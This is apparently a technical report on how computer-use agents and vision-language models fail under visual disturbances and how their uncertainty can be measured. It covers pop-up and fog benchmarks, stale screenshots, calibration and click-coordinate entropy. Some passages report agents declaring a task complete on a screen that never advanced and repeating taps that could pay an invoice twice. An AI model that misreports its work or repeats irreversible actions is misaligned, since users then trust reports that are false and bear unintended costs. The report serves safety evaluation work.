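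### Pop-ups, changed layouts and the AgentHijack benchmark

For disturbances on the screen itself, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, took the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld and applied nine corruptions to each, which gives 3,321 tasks. The corruptions fall into three classes:

- Visual disruptors change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different resolution, drawn marks, subtitles and overlapping windows.
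- Unexpected operations change the screen without the agent's doing: a stray click on a menu or button, or a minimized application.
- Environment errors are there from the start: a lost network connection or a demand for login verification.

Sun and colleagues tested nine agents, which worked from screenshots alone. Their reported averages, such as 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, include the run without corruption, but the averages below leave it out.

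| Agent | Success, clean | Average success, nine corruptions | Share of success lost | Most damaging corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 25% | pop-ups |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 27% | verification |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 12.8% | 21% | verification |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 7.1% | 36% | pop-ups |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.6% | 31% | overlapping windows |
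| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 35% | pop-ups |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 2.9% | 31% | pop-ups |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 2.3% | 47% | pop-ups |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 4.0% | 1.4% | 65% | minimized application |

Some corruptions do much more harm than others. Marks and subtitles lowered the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Pop-ups cut that rate from 24.2% to 10.3%, and a changed resolution cut it to 11.7%. Its average success rate was 17.5% under visual disruptors, 21.7% under unexpected operations and 16.3% under environment errors.

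Sun and colleagues also found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked on a pop-up even though the button it needed was fully visible. A monitor that only checks whether the target is covered would miss some of these failures. If a window closed unexpectedly, the agent might attribute this to its own last action. It also kept trying when there was no network connection.

The verification result is weaker evidence about perception. Some of these tasks require a password the agent doesn't have, so the agent should stop and tell someone. AgentHijack scores whether the final state meets the goal, so an agent that stops for a good reason scores no better than one that guesses passwords.

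The agents tested in AgentHijack are also dated. They had at most 15 steps per task, and the weakest solved only about 15 of the 369 tasks without corruption, so their percentage losses are based on very few tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit, but only 41.7% when counting only tasks completed in full. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that evaluation. AgentHijack is therefore useful for choosing which triggering conditions to test, but not for estimating how much performance a current agent would lose.

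Newer tests on phones support this, although they cover only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 116 tasks with disturbances such as larger fonts, a rotated screen, pop-ups and lost taps. Success rates fell by 13 to 36 percentage points, and the larger models had no clear advantage. When the layout changed, agents often tapped where a button would have been in the old layout. Some then repeated the same tap, in extreme cases dozens of times. This wastes steps on a test phone, but in the accounting software the agent may press another button that is now in that place.

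Delayed and lost taps did the least damage in most agents because the agents tried again. The invoice agent would pay twice if it did the same. A benchmark in which repeating an action is harmless can therefore reward behaviour that is dangerous in a payment system. In other failures, the agent didn't notice that a tap had been lost, carried on with its plan, and declared the task complete on a screen that had never advanced. The invoice agent would then report a payment that it never made.

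### Stale screenshots

Su and colleagues measured how often the screen changes between the screenshot and the click in a way that invalidates the action. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large VLM, this happened in 17.4% of steps on a sample of 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks. In another 9.6% of steps, the agent took its next screenshot before the screen was ready.

Most of these steps did little harm. Su and colleagues' monitor cut the share of stale actions to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that an agent can often recover from a misplaced click on a desktop. Recovering from a mistaken payment is harder, so the rate of stale actions matters more for the invoice agent than these success rates suggest.

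Some actions based on an outdated image fail safely. In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, an authenticator code on the screen changes after two seconds, while the model is still working. The agent entered the old code in all 100 trials. A real login page would reject an expired code, and the agent could try again. A re-sorted payment queue has no such check, because the software will pay the invoice in any row.

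### Screens that look the same

Even a current, sharp screenshot may not show what the agent needs to know. Solodko and Wagle (2026) studied this problem at Microsoft in *SCREENSEARCH*, using software that explored 11 desktop applications and recorded about a million screenshots. The software merged near-identical screens into 31,146 states and logged what followed each action. If the same click on the same-looking screen leads to different results, the cause may be something the screenshot doesn't show, such as permissions or clipboard contents.

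The software turns this into an ambiguity score. For each action it computes the normalized entropy of the screens that follow, which is 0 if the result is always the same and 1 if the results are evenly spread. D is the average over all actions tried in that state, weighted by how often the software tried each one. With few trials, the score stays close to a default of 0.5. For n trials it is

u = (n × D + 20 × 0.5) / (n + 20).

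Suppose the software tries only "Pay" on a form. In 10 of 20 trials it gets a normal confirmation, and in the other 10 it gets a warning that somebody has already paid. Then D is 1 and u is 0.75. After 180 trials with the same split, u would be 0.95.

A high dispersion score does not identify its cause. In one test, the same Notepad window appeared with either "alpha" or "beta" on the clipboard. "Paste" always gave the same result for a given clipboard, but the pooled results had a dispersion of 1. Artificially delaying the clipboard update gave almost the same score, 0.971, even though the starting condition did not vary. Solodko and Wagle could separate the two cases only because they knew the condition behind each trial, which a deployed agent usually doesn't know. Merging errors can also raise the score, because the software treats screens as identical when their layout and text overlap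 by at least 93%, and some of these screens may differ visibly.

The next test was of how an agent can find out what is hidden. The agent had to type a word that depended on the clipboard's contents. Without further information, it was right in 10 of 20 runs, which is chance. When it first pasted the text, read it and clicked "Undo", it was right in all 20. Opening and closing the File menu was just as harmless but didn't show what was on the clipboard, and accuracy stayed at half.

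A second screenshot of the same form would be as useless to the invoice agent as the File menu, but opening the payment history would show whether somebody had already paid. The Notepad test is easier than real work because the experimenters knew what was hidden and which action would reveal it. An invoice agent's developer has to work that out for each form. Clicking "Pay" is irreversible, and Solodko and Wagle recommend putting irreversible actions behind a gate in any deployment outside a sandbox.

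### A gauge in a boiler room

Physical tasks have some of the same triggering conditions but can have worse consequences. For example, a robot might drive through a boiler room every night and photograph the pressure gauges for a VLM to read. The operating domain is eight known gauges, photographed from one metre away with the lights on. One night, condensation covers the glass of a gauge. The needle is at 9.5 bar, but the model reports 6 bar, a typical value for that kind of boiler. The agent logs the pressure as normal and doesn't alert anyone.

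The harm here comes from an omission. If the boiler bursts, it could kill someone, which is level 4 on the invoice scale and the top severity class in ISO 26262. Declining to act is also less safe than it is for the invoice agent. An unpaid invoice may cost a late fee, but pressure can keep rising while the robot waits, so when the robot abstains it also has to alert a person. The robot can drive around to photograph the gauge from another angle, which helps against a reflection but not if the whole glass has fogged up.

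### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A car's maker chooses the cameras, their positions and the software that reads them, and conditions such as fog and low sun change little over the years. By contrast, the company that deploys an agent often has no control over the applications the agent uses. Their makers can move a button overnight, so test results can go out of date even when the agent hasn't changed. The invoice agent still has a fairly narrow domain, but a general assistant may have to deal with any application or document its user opens, and its developers cannot list the triggering conditions for all of them.

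The deployer also knows less about the model. A carmaker that trains its own perception software can inspect its internal activity and decide when to update it. A company that rents a VLM may receive only text, perhaps with some token probabilities, which makes some measures of self-uncertainty unavailable. The provider may also replace the model, and the company may then need to retest any threshold it has set.

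One large advantage of agents is that they can often stop without danger. The motorway assistant had 1.9 seconds to start braking, but an agent can usually wait until the next day to pay an invoice. It can also take another screenshot, open another page or undo its last step.

However, looking again takes time, so a second look is most useful when the screen has stopped changing. Chen and Wang had an agent click on a balloon that drifted across the screen at two pixels per second. The original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. When the controller restarted the model on a newer screenshot, every click missed because the balloon drifted away during the second round of computation. When the balloon instead jumped once and then stayed still, a restart worked in 99 of 100 trials.

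Long tasks also make human supervision harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 in a simulation of real delays. Few people will watch an agent for that long in case it misreads a number, so its developer, like a carmaker, cannot count on the user to stay attentive.

Even a mistake that is easy to undo can cause harm if nobody notices it in time. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an early computer-use agent, lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" as a risk, and the company added confirmation prompts before critical actions. Sherwood News reported that in one OpenAI test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, including emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medication. Nobody can recall an email once its recipient has read it. The reminder can be corrected in seconds,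 but a user who trusts it may not discover the error until they have missed a dose.

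## Uncertainty read from the model itself

Suppose the invoice agent's VLM has read a faint scan, and the company wants to know how likely the reading is to be wrong before the agent clicks "Pay". The easiest source of evidence is the VLM itself. It provides several signals, which differ mainly in how much model access and computation they need.

### Token probabilities and entropy

A VLM writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one. Suppose the scan shows £1,150, and the agent's software asks the model to choose between four readings: A (£1,150), B (£7,150), C (£4,150) and D (£1,750). The program takes the probabilities of the four letters at the first token of the answer and rescales them to add up to 1. The highest of the four is the internal confidence. Entropy uses all four:

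H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 2 bits if all four are equally likely. The probabilities below are invented.

| Scan | A (correct) | B | C | D | Internal confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
| Faint | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.39 bits |
| Smudged, so that the 1 looks like a 7 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.35 bits |

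The faint scan has an entropy of 1.39 bits (0.44 from A, 0.52 from B, 0.24 from C and 0.19 from D), so a threshold of 1 bit would hold this payment for a person to check. But the same threshold would let the smudged invoice through with the wrong amount, because entropy measures only how spread out the model's probabilities are, and a misleading image can concentrate them on a wrong answer.

Longer answers need an average. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the mean probability of the T tokens in the answer,

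c = (1/T) Σ p(y_t | y_<t, x),

where x is the image and question, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses the geometric mean instead, exp((1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)), which falls further when a single token is unlikely.

Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of token probabilities can hide a doubtful digit. Suppose the model reads a five-digit invoice number with one token per digit, giving four tokens a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.40. The arithmetic mean is 0.87 and the geometric mean 0.83, but the probability of the whole number is only 0.38. Because one wrong digit makes the whole invoice number wrong, the lowest token probability is a better warning here than either average.

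Token probabilities require no extra computation, but the provider has to return them. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) could get them from only two of the six proprietary models they tested. For clicks, researchers compute entropy over screen coordinates or draw a region that should contain the target.

### Repeated sampling

If the provider returns only text, a program can ask the same question n times with random sampling. The agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, max_k n_k / n. If ten samples for the faint scan give A six times, B three times and C once, the agreement is 0.6 and the entropy of the counts is 1.30 bits.

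These values are close to those in the table because, at the standard sampling temperature, the program draws each one-token answer from exactly those probabilities. Ten samples therefore give only a noisy estimate of them and take ten times the computation. The standard error of the agreement is about 0.15. Sampling doesn't help with the smudged scan either, because the chance that all ten samples agree on £7,150 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

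Sampling is more informative when the model reasons before it answers, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. With free-form answers, the program also has to treat "£1,150" and "1150 pounds" as the same answer, which semantic entropy is designed to do.

### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network M times, with different units missing each time. A deep ensemble runs the image through M separately trained networks instead. Either way, the result is M probability distributions p_m with an average p̄, and the disagreement between them is

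I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

The disagreement between networks estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose two networks choose between £1,150 and £7,150. If one gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks give an even split, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but the disagreement is zero, and the digit itself is probably unclear. The smudged 1 could also lead both networks to make the same confident mistake, in which case both the entropy and the disagreement would be low.

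A company that rents its model can use neither Monte Carlo dropout nor an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout needs the model's weights and M passes per answer. Many developers of large language models train them without dropout, so these networks haven't learned to work with missing units. An ensemble also multiplies the training compute by M. This is practical for the smaller networks in cars, where researchers have compared ensembles with autoencoders, but rarely for a VLM.

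### Probes of internal activity

In the simplest kind of probe, a program takes the vector h of activity in one layer, usually at the last token of the question, and computes

P(error) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits w and b to past questions for which the correct answers are known. The calculation is almost free, but it needs access to the internal activity, and a new version of the model needs a new probe.

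A model may hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) applied probes to a VLM's state before it had written anything. The probes identified the items in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The study evaluated the probes separately on tasks with four, six and eight candidate items because the models' success rates differ widely between them. A probe on the pooled data could score well just by detecting which tasks are harder.

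Probes that predict errors before an answer appears have had moderate success on text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758, based on 412 answers, 45 of which were wrong.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object. A probe of the internal state of one 8-billion-parameter model separated edited from original images with scores of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's immediate answer. After step-by-step reasoning, the model was right about only 29% of the edited images. Some information may therefore be lost between the model's internal state and its answer. But the probe may also have detected traces of the editing, which would not be present in a photograph of a real machine with a missing part.

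### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives along with its answer when prompted to. This method works with any provider if the model complies. In Ferdous's pilot, SmolVLM, a small open model, gave a readable number in only one of 15 attempts.

The confidence a model states may also depend little on how it reached its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B describes the image, reasons about it and then rates its confidence in each step. When the study varied the description or the reasoning, the distribution of visual confidence scores hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, where 0 means identical distributions). The share was higher, at 70% to 79%, in a version of the model trained for better calibration.

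An abstain option adds a choice such as "I cannot tell" to the question. If the model picks it, the agent doesn't act. The developer has no threshold to set but has to choose the wording, which matters a great deal.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | token probabilities | none |
| Repeated sampling | text only | n − 1 more answers |
| Monte Carlo dropout | model weights | M − 1 more passes |
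| Deep ensemble | M trained models | M − 1 more passes, after M training runs |
| Probe | internal activity and labelled errors | almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | text only | a few tokens |
| Abstain option | text only | a few tokens |

### Confidence in fog

A useful signal has to fall when the image gets worse. In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with simulated fog on 1,000 everyday photographs. Their software estimated the distance z of each point in the scene and mixed its brightness J with the brightness B of the fog:

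I = J e^(−βz) + B (1 − e^(−βz)).

The density β determines the visibility, V = 3.912/β, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. At 13.8 m, a typical distance in these scenes, 42% of the original light signal survives when visibility is 62.5 m, but only 3% survives when visibility is 15.6 m.

Visibility fell from 250 m to 1.95 m over eight levels, halving each time. At each level, five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to choose the name of the object in a red box from four options. One model saw only the first 400 images, and another only the first 600. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B are typical of four of the five models.

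| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

At 1.95 m, all five models were guessing, as they were no more accurate than on a plain grey image. Four of them still had a mean internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84 and a mean verbalized confidence of 0.61 to 1.00. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, had an internal confidence that fell with its accuracy, to 0.38, but it was only 0.70 on clear images, where the model was right 85% of the time.

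On a subset of 300 images, Fauzan and Surya told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear, but this made little difference. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B gave an average of 96% at 1.95 m, higher than without it.

Fauzan and Surya summarize the delay between failure and warning as a blind-spot width,

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware).

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-image value to chance. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the halfway point between 99% and 25% is 62%, which it reaches at 12.4 m. V_aware is the same halfway point for the warning signal. The model's internal confidence would have to fall to about 0.62 and never does, so V_aware must be below 1.95 m and W is at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80. The fog would have to be more than six times as thick as it was at V_acc for this signal to reach its halfway point, if it ever does. The distances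 depend on an uncertain depth estimate, but a scale error cancels out in the ratio.

W describes only the average level of a signal. A score can rank answers well even if its average hardly moves, and at 15.6 m Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence still detected errors with an AUROC of 0.89. At 1.95 m the AUROC was 0.53, but no score could have done much better, because when the image contains nothing, a guess is right only by luck. A perfectly calibrated model would report a confidence of 0.25 for every answer and also have an AUROC of 0.5, but any sensible threshold would stop all its answers.

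The main problem at low visibility is that the model's confidence stays high enough to pass a confidence check. Fauzan and Surya also ran the test with simulated water in place of fog. Across the four lowest visibility levels in both tests, about half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers had an internal confidence of at least 0.9, but only 45% of those answers were correct.

### Why the wording of the abstain option matters

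When the abstain option gave a reason, "the image is too unclear to decide", Qwen3-VL-2B reached the halfway point at about 14 m, slightly before its accuracy did (W = −0.06). When the option was "I don't know", the model reached that point only at about 8 m (W = 0.18), and under water it never chose the option on more than 30% of questions. The wording mattered less for the other three confident models, and both versions worked for two of them.

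Fauzan and Surya conclude that the option works as a cue. One plausible explanation is that "the image is too unclear" describes the picture, so a model can match it to the image as it would "dog" or "bicycle", while "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge and gives it less to match. The cue can also cause false alarms, as when SmolVLM2 chose the longer option on 96% of clear images.

The cue also failed when the question had a yes or no answer. When asked "Is the object inside the red box a dog?" with the same third option, the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of questions at 7.8 m. By 1.95 m they answered "No" almost every time, with an internal confidence of 0.92 to 1.00. "No" is a natural answer when nothing is visible, but it is dangerous in an agent. If the invoice agent's software asks the model whether the word "disputed" appears on a scan too faint to read,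 it may get a confident "No" and release the payment. Asking the model to copy out the invoice's status at least allows it to report that the status is unreadable.

A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C, a common robustness benchmark, would have concluded that fog was not a problem. Fauzan and Surya found that the benchmark's five fog levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m. At those distances, the models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear images.

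### Confidence in the dark

Ferdous's study (July 2026) gives a more favourable picture of internal confidence, up to a point. It tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM on 100 photographs of food, again with four options. The models saw each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage, including glare, blur and low light, at three levels each. Each condition therefore has only about 100 images.

Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition and was usually no better than chance at detecting errors. Its token probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in most conditions and 0.82 to 0.91 under glare. Some of these figures rest on very few errors. On the undamaged images, the model was 99% accurate and made a single error, so the AUROC of 0.92 means only that this error had a lower token probability than 92% of the correct answers.

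Internal confidence worked as an error signal when errors were rare, but failed at the darkest level (15% brightness with added noise), where most answers were wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while mean internal confidence fell by only 0.057. Its AUROC dropped to 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75 that includes chance. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 and its AUROC to 0.54.

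*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a follow-up by Ferdous, complicates this result. In it, the same Qwen2-VL-2B was right 60% of the time at the same level of darkness, and Ferdous doesn't explain the difference. The follow-up accepted correct answers that ignored the requested format. If the original study marked some of these as errors, its accuracy and AUROC would both be too low, because it would have counted confident, correct answers as confident mistakes.

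The follow-up also compared a 2-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, both compressed to 4 bits per weight. The average AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger, while that of verbalized confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. On the darkest images, the larger model was still right 80% of the time, and its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.89.

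Ferdous then set a threshold on clean images so that each model answered 90% of them, and used the same threshold for the damaged images. The larger model answered only 39% of the darkest images and made no mistakes on those. One would want the invoice agent to behave this way, although 39 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 7%. Under severe glare, the smaller model answered 65% of the images and got 18% of those wrong.

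Compression can damage the signal with little loss of accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Storing the smaller model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its average accuracy from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

The fog and low-light results are compatible. Qwen2-VL-7B's high accuracy in the dark shows that those images still contained considerable information, whereas the thickest fog left none. The studies also used different model families and tasks. For conditions as bad as severe low light, Ferdous recommends a separate check of the image before it reaches the model, and Fauzan and Surya suggest the same for fog.

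### Why rescaling cannot repair a constant score

Developers often correct overconfident models with temperature scaling, which fits a single number T on a set of test answers and uses it to stretch or compress the scores. For a stated confidence c, the corrected value is

c′ = σ(logit(c) / T), with logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

A common measure of the result is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

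ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

Ferdous applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B. On undamaged images, the model stated a confidence of about 0.90 and was right 99% of the time, so it was slightly underconfident. The best fit for these images was T = 0.5, which raised 0.90 to 0.99 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest images, the model stated about 0.87 but was right only 22% of the time. The same correction raised 0.87 to 0.98 and increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

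A different temperature would not have solved the problem. The model states almost the same number for images on which it is right 99% and 22% of the time, and a formula that sees only that number must return almost the same result for both. If half the images are clean and half are dark, the best single value is about 0.6, which is wrong by nearly 0.4 in each case. In the terms of information theory, with S the score, E the event of an error and f any correction,

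I(f(S); E) ≤ I(S; E).

If S is constant, both sides are zero. The correction needs another input, such as the brightness of the image.

Ferdous tested temperature scaling only on stated confidence. Token probabilities usually vary more, so rescaling them can help, but they can also be nearly constant. Erol found that a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence of about 0.999 throughout 2,000 general questions about photographs, though it answered 55.6% of them correctly. The model whose token probabilities did so well on photographs of food is from the same family and about the same size, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

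In Ferdous's follow-up, the stated confidence of the uncompressed smaller model was well calibrated but nearly useless, like the constant 0.9 in the example of the 20 clicks. Its ECE was only 0.011, better than the 0.053 of the model's token probabilities, but its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for the token probabilities.

### Step-by-step reasoning and conflicting evidence

Images can also be sharp but wrong, like a stale screenshot. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) comes closer to this case. Each test starts with video, sound and text about one subject, such as a barking dog, and then replaces one, two or all three with material about something else. Ten models had to answer a question about the original subject or abstain.

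When two of the three sources were wrong, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its mean confidence went from 99.7% to 98.5%. When all three were wrong, human annotators judged abstention correct in about 98% of cases, but no model abstained in more than 82%.

Step-by-step reasoning made the confidence scores worse. In six of the eight models with token probabilities, confidence was at or near 100% however many sources were wrong. A likely cause is that the score then measures something else. If r is the reasoning the model writes and a its answer, the probability of the answer given the input x is

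p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | r, x).

After the model has written "the first digit is a 7, so the amount is £7,150", the probability of the final answer given that reasoning and the input, p(a | r, x), is close to 1. The uncertainty lies in whether the model might have written a 1 instead. If 60% of its reasoning leads to £1,150 and 40% to £7,150, every answer may still have a confidence near 100%. Repeatedly sampling the reasoning and the answer together would reveal the split, but this requires several complete runs.

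Reasoning brought the rate of abstention closer to human judgment in eight of the ten models, mostly because they abstained less when one reliable source remained. However, some models also abstained less when all three sources were wrong. Gemini 2.0's abstention rate in those cases fell from 81% to 51% when it reasoned first. An agent that reasons before each payment may therefore become more accurate but also harder to stop.

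### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small models, and the proprietary models, such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are out of date. Newer systems still make more mistakes on some damaged images. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on questions with text, images and sound. Heavy visual noise lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84% to 74%, while low resolution made almost no difference. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model's confidence would have flagged the extra errors.

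Kim and Moon's November 2026 study covers more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with 27 open ones. They showed each model three examples of damaged images and asked it to estimate what share of 100 similar questions it would get right. Most of the open models overestimated how much blur and occlusion would reduce their accuracy. In the fog result, by contrast, models hardly lowered their confidence in individual answers. A model may predict that blur reduces accuracy in general without lowering its confidence when it answers a question about a particular blurred image.

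GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses under blur, compression, occlusion and noise much better than the open models did. But the average loss of other models was a slightly better guide than even their predictions. A company could therefore learn more about its model's losses from published test results than from asking the model.

Token probabilities contained information that the models' stated predictions lacked. Kim and Moon measured how well each signal matched a model's particular strengths and weaknesses across 11 kinds of visual task, after adjusting for difficulty shared by all models. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, token probabilities scored 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.78 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The models' stated predictions scored −0.45 and −0.03, respectively.

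These figures describe kinds of task and levels of damage, so they don't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra's confidence drops on a particular invoice it misreads. Kim and Moon also switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level in the proprietary models, but agents often run with more reasoning. Their study doesn't include the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

Results from the small models are not a safe basis for predicting how large ones behave. Token probabilities became more informative between 2 and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models may do better still, but reasoning could cancel the gain. A company can test its own agent by taking a few hundred invoices with known contents, making them fainter in steps until the model is only guessing, and recording accuracy and confidence at each step. If confidence stays high after accuracy has collapsed,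 no threshold on that score will protect payments from misread invoices.

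## Uncertainty estimates for clicks by computer-use agents

Once the invoice agent has read the amount, it has to click "Pay", and its model writes the click as text too. In this step, which developers call grounding, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "click Pay" and writes a pair of coordinates, for example (502, 318). Some open models write each coordinate as three digits on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. The agent's software then converts the grid position to pixels, so on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, 502 becomes pixel 964.

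One wrong digit makes an invoice number wrong, but a click can land anywhere inside the "Pay" button, so uncertainty between the coordinates 502 and 504 doesn't matter if both are inside it. However, a near miss isn't necessarily less harmful than a distant one, since a click two pixels below "Save draft" may do nothing or may press "Submit".

Most benchmarks count a click as correct only if it falls inside a box drawn around the target. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule rejects some clicks that work. The researchers carried out three models' clicks in a code-hosting application and an online shop. About one in five rejected clicks in the code-hosting application and one in three in the shop had the same effect as clicking the target, often because the page had two links to the same place. On ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of everyday phone, desktop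 and web screens, 6.4% of all rejected clicks would have worked, as would 14.4% of rejected clicks on web pages. A model that is uncertain which of two equivalent links to click may therefore get a high risk score even though neither click would do any harm.

### Place-aware coordinate entropy

In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, proposed a score called place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE). It takes the entropy of each coordinate digit and weights it by the digit's place value:

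u = Σ v_k H(p_k) / Σ v_k,

where p_k is the model's probability distribution for digit k, v_k is 100, 10 or 1, and the sums run over the digits of both coordinates. (The paper puts a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means more confidence.) The hundreds digits get 100/111 of the weight, or 90%.

The reason is the distance between the candidate points. If a model is uncertain between coordinates 502 and 602, the points may be 192 pixels apart on the 1,920-pixel screen, probably on different controls. Points at 502 and 508 are about 12 pixels apart and often on the same button.

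Li and colleagues illustrate this with two clicks by EvoCUA-8B, an open agent, in the statistics program Stata. They use natural logarithms, so ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 2.30. The tens values below follow from the two averages.

| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy of the tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Entropy of the units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
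| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| PACE | 0.35 | 1.90 |

The plain average ranks the correct click as riskier than the incorrect one, and PACE reverses the order. Asking the model whether each click was correct didn't distinguish the two, because it gave "yes" a probability of 0.98 both times.

The main test used ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks in professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, with large screens and small targets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong clicks.

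| Agent | PACE | Plain average of digit entropies | Spread of ten sampled clicks | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.40–0.55 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.42–0.76 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.40–0.74 |

PACE needs no extra runs of the model, while the sampled scores need ten. Most of its advantage comes from using only the coordinate digits. MAI-UI-8B's confidence, averaged over every token in its response, was 0.94 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where only 49% of its clicks were right, and 0.95 on the easier ScreenSpot-v2, where 94.5% were right. The averages are probably so close because the response also contains brackets and command names, which the model can predict with near certainty on any screen.

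The place weights add only about 0.02 to the AUROC on average, and they can make the score worse for near misses. When Li and colleagues looked only at errors of less than 50 pixels, the plain average did better than PACE for two of the three agents. A developer who mainly worries that an agent will confuse "Submit" with an adjacent "Save draft" button may be better off without the weights.

The formula can also raise false alarms near round numbers. If a button is centred on 500, 498 and 502 are both safe, but they have different hundreds digits. An even split of probability between them gives the hundreds digit an entropy of 0.69 and the coordinate a PACE of at least 0.62, well above the 0.35 of the correct click in the example.

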